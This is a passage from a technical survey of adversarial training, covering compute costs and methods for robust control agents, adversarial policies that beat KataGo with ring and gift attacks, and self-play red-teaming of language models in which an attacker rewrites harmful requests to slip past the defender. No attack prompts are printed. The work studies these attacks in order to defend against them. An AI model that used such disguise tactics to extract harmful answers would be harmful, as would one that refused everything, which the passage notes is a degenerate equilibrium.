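Alternating training with equal turns (k = 1) takes twice as many steps as training the agent alone. A nested loop in which the adversary takes ten steps for each of the agent's (k = 10) takes eleven times as many, so a task that the agent learns alone in 2 million steps takes 22 million.

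### Steps, opponents, tuning and memory

Every run records what both players did, so it could in principle train both. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent works this way and needs no extra steps. Alternating training and nested loops need extra steps because the adversary trains against one fixed agent and needs data on how that agent reacts to each new attack. Old runs show only how earlier versions of the agent reacted. Nakanishi and colleagues give this as the reason earlier alternating methods didn't use off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which save steps by learning from stored runs of older policies.

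In their experiments, PPO used 5 million steps on the half-cheetah, while ATLA, the alternating method with false observations, used 10 million. They also paired a SAC agent with a PPO adversary. On the hopper, SAC alone used 0.5 million steps and the pair used 5.5 million, the formula's total for k = 10.

Training against a population of opponents takes even more steps. If each of N adversaries takes k steps for every one of the agent's T steps, the total is (1 + Nk)T. Methods that keep sets of agents and adversaries, such as GRAD, also have to estimate the payoff for each agent-adversary pair. With ten agents and ten adversaries, 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each of the 100 pairs add up to 5 million steps.

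Tuning and failed runs multiply the amount of training needed. An adversary has its own settings, such as its learning rate and the length of its turns. Trying three values for each of two extra settings takes nine times as many training runs as tuning an ordinary agent and, if k = 1, 18 times as many steps. If only half of the runs produce a usable agent, each usable agent takes two runs on average.

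Training policies for simulated robots takes little memory. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses policy networks with two layers of 64 units. For the half-cheetah, such a network has about 5,700 weights, which take up 23 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to about 91 kilobytes. For a network with a billion weights, these four numbers per weight take up 16 gigabytes, and each additional player or critic of that size needs another 16 gigabytes.

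### Second derivatives in Stackelberg updates

The Stackelberg update of Huang and colleagues adds a term for how the adversary will respond to a change in the agent. At the adversary's best reply, its gradient is zero. If the agent's weights θ change slightly, the adversary's weights ω must shift to bring the gradient back to zero, and the size of that shift depends on second derivatives. Let F be the adversary's objective, H the matrix of its second derivatives in ω, and g the gradient of the agent's return in ω. The update requires a vector v that satisfies

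(λI − H)v = g,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the equation solvable. Multiplying v by the mixed second derivatives of F in θ and ω gives the extra term.

With n weights, H has n² entries. For 10,000 weights, that is 100 million entries, or about 400 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. For a million weights, H takes up about 4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single graphics processor. Solving the equation directly takes a number of operations proportional to n³.

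The conjugate gradient method solves the equation without storing H. It needs only the product of H with one vector at a time, which two gradients are enough to approximate:

Hv ≈ [∇F(ω + hv) − ∇F(ω)] / h, for a small number h.

If the function ½vᵀAv − gᵀv, where A = λI − H, curves upwards in every direction, its lowest point is the solution. The method moves downhill on this function, choosing each new direction so that moving along it doesn't undo the progress from earlier steps. For the equations 2v₁ + v₂ = 1 and v₁ + 2v₂ = 0, it starts at (0, 0), moves to (0.5, 0) and then reaches the exact solution, (2/3, −1/3). Each step uses A only to multiply one vector.

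For a million weights, each vector takes 4 megabytes, and the method stores only a few. An exact answer may take up to n steps, but a few dozen often give a good approximation. With 20 steps and two gradients per step, an update takes about 40 gradient computations instead of one.

This saves memory but doesn't remove the other difficulties. The second derivatives are noisy because they come from sampled runs. If the adversary is far from its best reply, A may curve downwards in some direction and the method can fail. A larger λ prevents this but also shrinks the extra term, and Huang and colleagues note that the update eventually becomes an ordinary policy gradient. They suggest conjugate gradients but leave them to future work.

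Their method also trains a third player, the oracle that estimates the best possible return. In each round, the program collects as many runs with the oracle as with the agent, and then trains the oracle further. The adversary learns from these same runs, so it adds no steps, but the oracle at least doubles the total number of steps.

### Measured costs

The table lists steps, training times and hardware from four studies. A dash marks a figure missing from a study's main results. TD3 is another off-policy algorithm. PA-ATLA is a version of ATLA in which the adversary chooses a bad action and then searches for a false observation that makes the agent take it.

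| Study and task | Method | Environment steps | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andam and colleagues, half-cheetah | PPO, no adversary | 2 million | 1.18 h | Intel Xeon Platinum CPUs |
| | ATLA | 2 million | 2.53 h | same |
| | PA-ATLA | 2 million | 4.57 h | same |
| | Smoothness penalty | 2 million | 2.19 h | same |
| | WocaR | 2 million | 2.49 h | same |
| | Advis | 2 million | 1.67 h | same |
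| *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, walker | PPO, no adversary | 2 million | 1.60 h | AMD EPYC 7763 CPU, RTX 3090 GPU |
| | Optimal-adversary-aware PPO | 2 million | 3.05 h | same |
| | TD3, no adversary | 1 million | 1.87 h | same |
| | Optimal-adversary-aware TD3 | 1 million | 5.41 h | same |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, half-cheetah | PPO, no adversary | 5 million | – | – |
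| | ATLA | 10 million | – | – |
| | WocaR | 2 million | – | – |
| | SAC, no adversary | 1 million | – | – |
| | SAC agent with PPO adversary | 6 million | – | – |
| | VALT | 1 million | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues, highway and lunar lander | Stackelberg update with oracle | – | – | – |

ATLA takes about twice as long as PPO, as the formula suggests. The smoothness penalty and WocaR take almost as long as ATLA, although neither trains a second player. They use fewer environment steps than ATLA, but this saves little time because MuJoCo steps are fast. Collecting data from the simulator took only 0.25 of PPO's 1.18 hours. Updating the networks takes much longer with both methods than with PPO: 1.8 hours for the smoothness penalty and 2.1 for WocaR, against 0.92 for PPO.

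Saving steps matters much more on a physical robot. At 50 decisions a second, 2 million steps take 11 hours, and a learning adversary with k = 1 adds another 11.

Advis, the method Andam and colleagues propose, trained in 0.87 hours in its usual setup, faster than PPO. That setup used larger batches and ran five simulators in parallel, while the other methods ran two simulators. The 1.67 hours in the table is Advis's training time with batches close in size to those of the other methods.

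Optimal-adversary-aware TD3 takes almost three times as long as TD3 for the same number of training steps, mostly because it uses 15 to 20 gradient steps each time it searches for the worst disturbance. It matched TD3's natural return after half the training steps, but that took 2.70 hours, compared with 1.87 for TD3's full run. Stopping there would also give the agent only half of its robust training.

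Testing can take far more computing time than training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained 2,328 attackers against each method on each task. This took about 1,382 CPU-hours per method and task, whereas training an agent took two or three hours.

One reason to use so many attackers is that good settings for an attack don't carry over from one agent to another. In the Advis study, Andam and colleagues ran 432 versions of the same attack against six kinds of robust agent. The most damaging 5% of settings overlapped little between agents, so an attacker tuned on one agent may make another look safer than it is. The best attacks from random samples of up to 56 settings came close to the best from the full search of 432 but never beat them.

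### Penalising changes in the agent's actions

The simplest substitute for an adversary is a smoothness penalty, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced alongside the state-adversarial MDP. Training minimises the agent's ordinary loss plus

κ · max KL(π(· | s), π(· | s̃)),

where s is the true state, s̃ is any observation the attack could show in its place, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The search for the worst adversary over a whole run becomes a search for the observation that changes the action probabilities most at a single step. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the divergence is half the squared shift in the average action, measured in standard deviations.

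The program can bound this shift without searching. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, both inputs are 1, and an attack can move each of them by 0.1. The output must then lie between 0.7 and 1.3. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives a range that is certain to contain the network's output under every permitted attack. The range is usually too wide, because the calculation assumes the units in a layer can all reach their extremes together. More elaborate versions, known as convex relaxations, give tighter ranges.

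The penalty does not depend on the return, so it penalizes harmless and fatal changes of action alike. Its guarantee is the bound on lost return described earlier. Andam and colleagues correct the constant in that bound and replace the largest change over all states with an average. The correction barely changes the constant for γ = 0.99.

The penalty is also easy to implement badly. One version searches for the worst observation by taking noisy gradient steps from the true observation. The gradient there is exactly zero, so the search needs the noise to get started. Andam and colleagues found that the original program made the noise far too small early in training, and that later programs built on it inherited the error.

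### Worst-case critics

WocaR, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, brings the long-term return back in. It trains an extra critic to estimate the return under attack. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the critic's target is

r + γ min Q(s′, a),

where the minimum covers the actions that a false observation in s′ could make the agent take. The agent then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values.

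This uses the fact that, for a fixed agent, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. The critic solves that MDP by dynamic programming on the agent's own runs, so the adversary never has to act. The solution is approximate in three ways:

- The permitted actions form a box around the usual one. If a false observation can make a robot push with both legs or with neither, the box also contains pushing with one leg, which may tip the robot over. This makes the estimate too pessimistic.
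- A gradient search looks for the minimum in 50 steps and may miss it, which makes the estimate too optimistic.
- The runs contain no attacks. The critic therefore has to guess the value of states that the agent reaches only under attack.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* applies a similar idea to disturbed actions. Its critic takes the minimum value over all disturbances of at most ε to the next action. With exact calculations, repeating this update converges to the policy's return under the worst adversary, and alternating it with policy improvement leads to the best worst-case policy. The last step of the proof swaps a maximum over actions with a minimum over disturbances, which isn't valid in general. In finite games the conclusion holds without the swap, because a policy that can no longer improve already satisfies Shapley's equation.

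The deep learning version loses this guarantee. It estimates the critic with a network, finds disturbances by a short gradient search, and mixes natural and worst-case values roughly equally in the agent's objective. The gradients of these two objectives can conflict, so the TD3 version removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 1) become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Without this correction, the half-cheetah's natural return fell from 12,088 to 10,458.

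The strongest attack in the main tests uses the method's own type of critic, trained separately for each finished agent. On the hopper, it reduced the optimal-adversary-aware PPO agent's score to 2,575 and the ordinary PPO agent's to 1,473. The comparison treats the agents equally, but the attack solves the same equation by the same kind of search as the defence, so it may miss the same weaknesses. The main tests include no attacker trained separately by reinforcement learning, so they don't check for this.

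### An adversary derived from the agent's own critic

In VALT, Nakanishi and colleagues soften the adversary's problem until it has a formula for a solution. Let V(s, s̃) be the agent's expected return if the true state is s and it acts on the observation s̃. The adversary shows s̃ with a probability proportional to

p(s̃ | s) exp(−V(s, s̃)/α),

where p is a uniform distribution over the permitted observations and α controls how hostile the adversary is. QARL's adversary has the same form, with τ in place of α, but it has to learn its behaviour through reinforcement learning.

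VALT's adversary doesn't need its own critic. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary's value is the agent's with the sign reversed, and the formula can be computed from the agent's critic. One version of VALT trains a small network to imitate the formula. With a fixed probability, the other version shows the agent the worst observation it can find by gradient search, and otherwise it shows a random one.

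Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the critic's updates converge to the return under the softened adversary if the agent is fixed, and that each exact policy update leaves the policy at least as good as before if the adversary is fixed. Neither result shows that the agent and adversary converge together, and the softened adversary isn't the worst one. The stored runs also come from different conditions than the current policy would meet under attack. Training entirely on attacked observations worked on the half-cheetah but made the ant too pessimistic to learn properly. An even mix of attacked and true observations generally worked well.

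The table gives each method's lowest average return under any attack in their tests. VALT has two rows for its two versions.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| WocaR | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
| SAC, no defence | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
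| SAC agent with PPO adversary | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
| VALT, network imitates the formula | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |
| VALT, gradient search | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |

The clearest comparison is between VALT and the method it imitates, the SAC agent with a trained adversary. Both versions of VALT did much better on three tasks, using a quarter or less of the environment steps. On the hopper, even undefended SAC kept most of its return, so that task does little to distinguish the methods.

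VALT doesn't score highest on every task. On the walker, a plain smoothness penalty on SAC did slightly better than the better version of VALT. On the ant, the penalty with PPO scored highest, although it used 10 million steps and VALT used 3 million. Each result comes from the median training run, tested over 20 episodes, and the spread in scores between episodes was often above 1,000.

These tests also include an attack that follows the gradient of the agent's own critic, which SAC-based agents have. This attack reduced the half-cheetah agent's score to 4,647. The same agent scored at least 5,216 against the learned attackers, so leaving out the critic attack would have made VALT look more robust.

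### Reweighting the agent's own runs

Advis, from September 2026, uses runs the agent has already completed to estimate its worst-case return. It does this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to runs that would be more common under a different policy and less to rarer ones.

Suppose an agent makes two decisions and chooses the good action with probability 0.8, for a reward of 1 each time. An attack can reduce this probability to 0.6. Each good action then gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, each bad action gets 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the weight of a run is the product over its decisions. The agent's average reward is 1.6. The weighted average is

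0.64 × 0.5625 × 2 + 0.32 × 1.5 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 × 0 = 1.2,

which is exactly what the agent would earn under attack.

Advis uses the bounds on the network's output to find the attacked probabilities. It assigns the lowest probability an attack could cause to actions that turned out better than average, and the highest to other actions. An earlier method, Radial, uses the same probabilities but handles each step separately. Because Advis multiplies the weights along a run, it can account for damage that builds up over several steps.

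Multiplying the weights also causes the method's main difficulty. If every weight in a run of 1,000 steps is 0.99, the run's total weight is about 0.00004, and if every weight is 1.01, it is about 21,000. A few runs can dominate the average. To limit this, Andam and colleagues use short stretches of each run, limit or rescale the weights, and increase the strength of the attack gradually during training. Using short stretches loses part of the long-term view that distinguishes Advis from Radial.

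Andam and colleagues describe the estimates as unbiased or consistent, but this applies to the return of the policy whose probabilities the estimates use, and that return may not be the true worst case. Advis picks the worst probability for each action separately, and the worst probabilities for different actions may come from different false observations. With one good action and two bad ones, the worst probabilities might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3, so no real policy has them. Runs without attacks also rarely visit the states that a real attack would lead to.

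### Robustness as a constraint

In their other paper, Andam and colleagues bound the return lost to an attack in terms of these methods:

natural return − worst-case return ≤ (Radial's or WocaR's term) + c · (average change in action probabilities),

where c is a large constant. The last term is the smoothness penalty in another form. This gives a reason for a common practice, which is to add the penalty to other methods.

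They also replace the fixed weight on the penalty. The designer sets a tolerance η, such as 20%, and training maximises the natural return on condition that an attack costs at most that share of it. Let C be the estimated loss and Δ the limit. The weight λ changes after each round by

λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ)),

where ν is a step size. The weight rises while the estimated loss is too large and falls otherwise.

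In practice, the tolerance doesn't work as a limit. The program drops the terms for how much the policy changes between rounds, uses the largest reward in the current policy's runs instead of the largest possible one, and rescales the gradients so that the large constant doesn't overwhelm the return. With a tolerance of 20% on the hopper, the constrained version of Radial fell from 2,617 to 1,487 under attack, a loss of 43%. With 50% on the half-cheetah, the constrained smoothness penalty lost only 4%. (These are undiscounted returns, while the constraint concerns discounted ones.)

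A stricter tolerance can make the agent less robust. On the half-cheetah, the constrained version of Radial scored 888 under one learned attack when the tolerance was 10%, and 4,680 when it was 20%. The designer therefore still has to tune the tolerance, though 20% worked reasonably well across the tasks.

### Formulas that solve the inner problem exactly

For some disturbance sets, a penalty is exactly equivalent to an adversary. Suppose an adversary can change the rewards r(a) in a state to r′(a), where the list of changes has length at most β. If the agent chooses actions with probabilities π(a), its worst expected reward is

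Σ π(a) r(a) − β‖π‖,

where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The adversary does the most damage by lowering each reward in proportion to the probability of its action. With two actions, ‖π‖ is 1 for a definite choice and about 0.71 for a coin toss, so the penalty favours randomising. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) extended this to uncertain transitions, where the penalty also grows with the size of the estimated values.

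In a related result, Eysenbach and Levine (2022) proved that the entropy bonus SAC uses protects against certain changes in rewards and dynamics. Nakanishi and colleagues cite it when discussing why SAC held up so well on the hopper. But the result doesn't cover false observations, and undefended SAC fell from 10,985 to −51 on the half-cheetah.

These formulas keep the full guarantee for the sets they cover, but designers rarely want exactly those sets. A formula for independent changes in reward doesn't cover a heavier robot or a fogged camera, and no simple formula gives the worst input to a deep network.

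### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation draws the simulator's parameters at random for each run and trains the agent to do well on average. This average replaces the inner minimum, so the method needs no adversary or extra critic.

The average can hide the worst case. If wind comes 60% of the time, the delivery robot does best on average by always taking route A, which earns nothing in ice. Training on the average also gives the agent little incentive to prepare for rare failures. If a robot fails at only one combination of three parameters with ten values each, just one run in 1,000 will show the failure.

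*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* tests a related method that adds random noise to the agent's actions during training. The table gives returns under the strongest attack. The last row shows the better of two methods from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, both of which train an adversary.

| Method | Ant | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
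| TD3 | 719 | 740 | 621 | 2,941 |
| TD3 with random action noise | 2,130 | 1,064 | 778 | 2,902 |
| Optimal-adversary-aware TD3 | 2,853 | 1,172 | 914 | 3,228 |
| Trained adversary | 56 | 1,070 | 806 | 676 |

Random noise tripled the ant's return under attack but didn't help the half-cheetah. With PPO in place of TD3, noise lowered the walker's return under attack from 1,319 to 899. So adding noise takes little compute but is unreliable. The optimal-adversary-aware agents did best on all four tasks, though on the walker and the half-cheetah their lead over noise is smaller than the reported margins of error.

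Agents trained against the learned adversary did about as well as those trained with noise on the walker and the hopper, but much worse on the ant and the half-cheetah, where they had hardly learned to move and had natural returns of 705 and 1,461. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor had reported better results for their own methods, so this comparison may partly reflect tuning.

### Head to head against the same attackers

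The two papers by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou provide the broadest comparison under strong attacks. All the agents have the same network size and trained for 2 million steps, and each faced 2,328 learned attackers that falsify observations. The table gives each agent's return under the most damaging attacker.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 |
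| PA-ATLA | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| WocaR | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |
| Radial with smoothness penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| WocaR with smoothness penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| Constrained smoothness penalty | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Constrained version of Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |

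The study of Advis compares it only with the first five methods, which it beats on every task. To isolate each method's contribution, Andam and colleagues left out the smoothness penalty that earlier work had added to the rival methods. With the penalty restored, WocaR beats Advis on the half-cheetah and more than doubles Advis's score on the walker, while Advis leads only on the hopper. A designer choosing a method would want to compare the complete versions, and in that comparison the same group's other results contradict the claim that Advis is the most robust.

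The ranking also depends on how much weight the designer gives to the worst attacker. On the walker, Advis does better than the smoothness penalty if we average over the worst 2% of attackers (about 47) or fewer, and the penalty does better if we average over a larger share.

The two methods that train an adversary do badly here, even though they need the most computation. But ATLA scored only 343 on the half-cheetah, about a tenth of its score in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, where it had 10 million steps and a smoothness penalty. The attackers also differed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. With 2 million training steps, the methods that don't train an adversary are clearly the better choice on these tasks. With more steps, ATLA scored higher than WocaR on three of Nakanishi and colleagues' four tasks, but it had at least twice as many steps on each.

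## Go programs and language models trained against adversaries

Go is a good test of whether a larger network with more training would avoid the failures of the simulated robots, because the best programs play far better than any human and training one takes tens of thousands of GPU-days. The game is also zero-sum under its rules. The adversary is the other player, and its strength needs no cap because it can only make legal moves.

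### Adversaries that beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these studies began, uses games against itself (self-play) to train a neural network that proposes moves and predicts the winner. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and a setting called "visits" controls how many it examines.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. This is the inner problem of the max-min game, with the agent held fixed. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

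The first adversary was trained for 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of the amount used for KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevents such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

They trained a second adversary against the patched version for 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of KataGo's training by their estimate. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, where each move takes over an hour on a good home computer,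 it still won 72% of 50 games.

Both adversaries play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the ring attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, it won 47% of games against a defended version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

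In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions with this defence and tried two others. One was alternating training over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until its results levelled off, playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network might be why large rings were hard to judge.

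All the adversaries in the table use 600 visits. The last column gives the adversary's total training as a share of the defended program's, including any earlier adversary it started from. (Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo's training cost differently, so the original adversary's share is 10% here.)

| Program | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
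| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring and gift positions | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
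| | same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level with far less search than any of these settings uses. The transformer needs about 32,768 visits to match top humans.

Defending against a known attack was easy every time. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeated positions then stops it from recapturing. After the developer added positions from this attack and the new ring attack to the training data, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. But after only 293 more GPU-days of training, the 2023 adversary won 75% of games against the updated program.

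Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In rounds 5, 6 and 8 the adversary made little progress, so KataGo spent the following rounds training against a weak opponent. The ninth-round adversary could beat every earlier version of KataGo, so the lack of progress in round 5 did not mean that KataGo had become robust. Similarly, the fresh adversary's 4% win rate at 4,096 visits is weak evidence of robustness, because the ninth-round adversary won 59% against the same program.

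Each new KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every round, and each new adversary could usually beat the earlier KataGos. So the players didn't simply cycle as they do in the small games, but a longer loop did appear. The original KataGo beats the ninth-round version in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, the ninth-round version beats the original adversary, and the original adversary beats the original KataGo. The first of these results means that the defence made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. Perfect play would be both strong and robust, so the rules don't force this trade-off, and the loss must come from the training.

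### Why self-play can leave a policy exploitable

Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium. One is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies. KataGo instead improves against a recent copy of itself, in the positions the two copies happen to reach.

Suppose a game has a normal opening, which wins half the time, and a strange one, which loses to the right reply and wins against any other. The program replies wrongly to the strange opening, and its network rates that opening as hopeless. It therefore never plays the strange opening against itself, so training corrects neither mistake. The program wins half its games against itself, just as it would at an equilibrium, but it loses every game in which an opponent plays the strange opening. A separately trained adversary can find this opening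 because it doesn't share the program's misjudgement.

Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to stumble on, but a ring attack takes a long series of moves that KataGo evaluates as bad until the end. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, because the transformer, which also learned by self-play, had it too. This is an argument by elimination, and a limitation of deep networks in general could also explain the results. Both groups suggest training against populations of opponents, or using the regularised methods that reached expert level in the board game Stratego, but neither group tested these on Go.

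### What a win rate says about exploitability

Exploitability is easier to bound in Go than in the robot tasks, because we know the value of the game. If the players take each colour equally often and there are no draws, neither has an advantage, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half its games against anyone. Any opponent's win rate against a program, minus 50%, is therefore a lower bound on that program's exploitability, measured in win probability.

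For the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, the bound is 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. For the May 2024 version, it is 25 points at 4,096 visits and 6 at 65,536. The ninth-round adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits gives no bound, but losing that often to such a crude strategy is clearly a weakness.

We can't tell from these figures how close a program is to an equilibrium, because a stronger adversary might win more often. The bounds may have fallen because KataGo became more robust, or because its remaining weaknesses take longer to find.

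### One language model in both roles

For a language model, the adversary is a user who words a harmful request so that the model complies. Designers usually collect such requests, train the model to refuse them, and repeat the process when users find new ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains the attack and the defence together.

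A single model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a seed request, making a harmful one less obviously harmful or a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request. The model reasons privately in each role before it writes, and a separate judge model labels the request and the answer.

The defender gains reward for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward from these terms is the negative of the defender's. Both roles also gain reward for following the required format, and the attacker gains reward for keeping the seed's intent, so the full game isn't exactly zero-sum.

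Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a plain refusal. It can guarantee 0 by refusing everything, so its score at an equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and lower the score to −1, which would contradict this. They note that the theorem doesn't show that training converges, and "safe" here means safe according to the judge.

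The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, whereas language models usually sample their answers at random. Suppose the game's value is 0, and the defender answers one prompt perfectly half the time, scoring 1, and unsafely the other half, scoring −1. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by sending this prompt. The two players can therefore be in equilibrium with the attacker never sending it, even though half of the defender's answers to it would be unsafe.

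*MAGIC* (2026) rules this out by using a stricter solution, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The defender in the example would then always give the perfect answer.

Safety alone doesn't make the model useful either. In the simplified game, refusing everything is an equilibrium policy if there is at least one prompt for which no response is better than a refusal. This is why the harmless seeds and the penalty for refusing them matter in practice.

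### Safer models, and attackers that repeat themselves

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each run took about two to four hours on four GPUs, far less computation than KataGo's training. The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns show results on disguised requests from a public test set, and the third shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over GPT-4o's on ordinary requests.

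| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks, ordinary examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, ordinary examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play protected the model better than training on fixed attacks. Adding ordinary examples of helpful answers restored its conversational quality but removed some of the protection. Models trained only as defenders quickly became almost perfect against the fixed attacks and then did worse on new ones, much as KataGo did. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone, but the two methods took equally long when both included ordinary examples.

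The variety of the attacks depended on the defender learning too. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic out of a list of 35, whatever the seed request. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, because the defender learned to resist whichever one the attacker relied on. Training without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, and a Llama model trained this way answered only 53% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 94% when trained with private reasoning and ordinary examples.

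Some attacks still succeed against the finished models. An automated attack that refines one prompt at a time succeeded in 10.8% of cases against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8%. An attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation succeeded for 33 of 50 harmful behaviours, down from 38. Both attacks adapt to the model's answers, but the main tests don't include a new attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the finished model, which is the kind of attacker that defeated KataGo's defences.

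Exploitability wouldn't be very informative here even if we could calculate it. In the simplified game, one prompt that always gets an unsafe answer lowers the model's worst-case score to −1, the minimum, so a model with one such prompt has the same exploitability as a model with a million. Success rates distinguish between these models, but they are averages over a chosen list of requests and attacks, so they don't measure the distance from an equilibrium.

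### Should the attacker's reward be the exact opposite?

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender, and that training one set of weights for opposite aims may lead the attacker to refuse its task. However, Liu and colleagues' attacker kept producing varied attacks, so such refusal isn't inevitable.

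Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum rewards because they let the attacker win too easily. An attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, but such attacks are of no interest. Their method, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. A judge compares pairs of answers because language models are better at comparing answers than at scoring them one at a time. They report a defender that is both more helpful and harder to attack.

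*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model for both roles, with a judge that rates each answer from 1 to 5, but it makes the rewards exactly opposed so that the two roles can't both improve through a degenerate solution. This rules out collusion and keeps the max-min guarantee that AdvGame lacks, but it allows gibberish, which AdvGame's rewards discourage.

Paulus and colleagues also claim that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium when each policy is a table. The game penalises both players for moving away from their starting models, which gives each player's optimisation problem a single best solution. They argue that because the defender receives the prompt before it answers, its best answer doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. The attacker then optimises against these answers.

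This works only if the prompt reveals whether the request is harmful. A nurse and a poisoner might ask about a dangerous dose in the same words, so the defender's best answer depends on how often each kind of seed leads to that question. The attacker controls that frequency, so the two problems can't be solved separately.

### An equilibrium between rival answers

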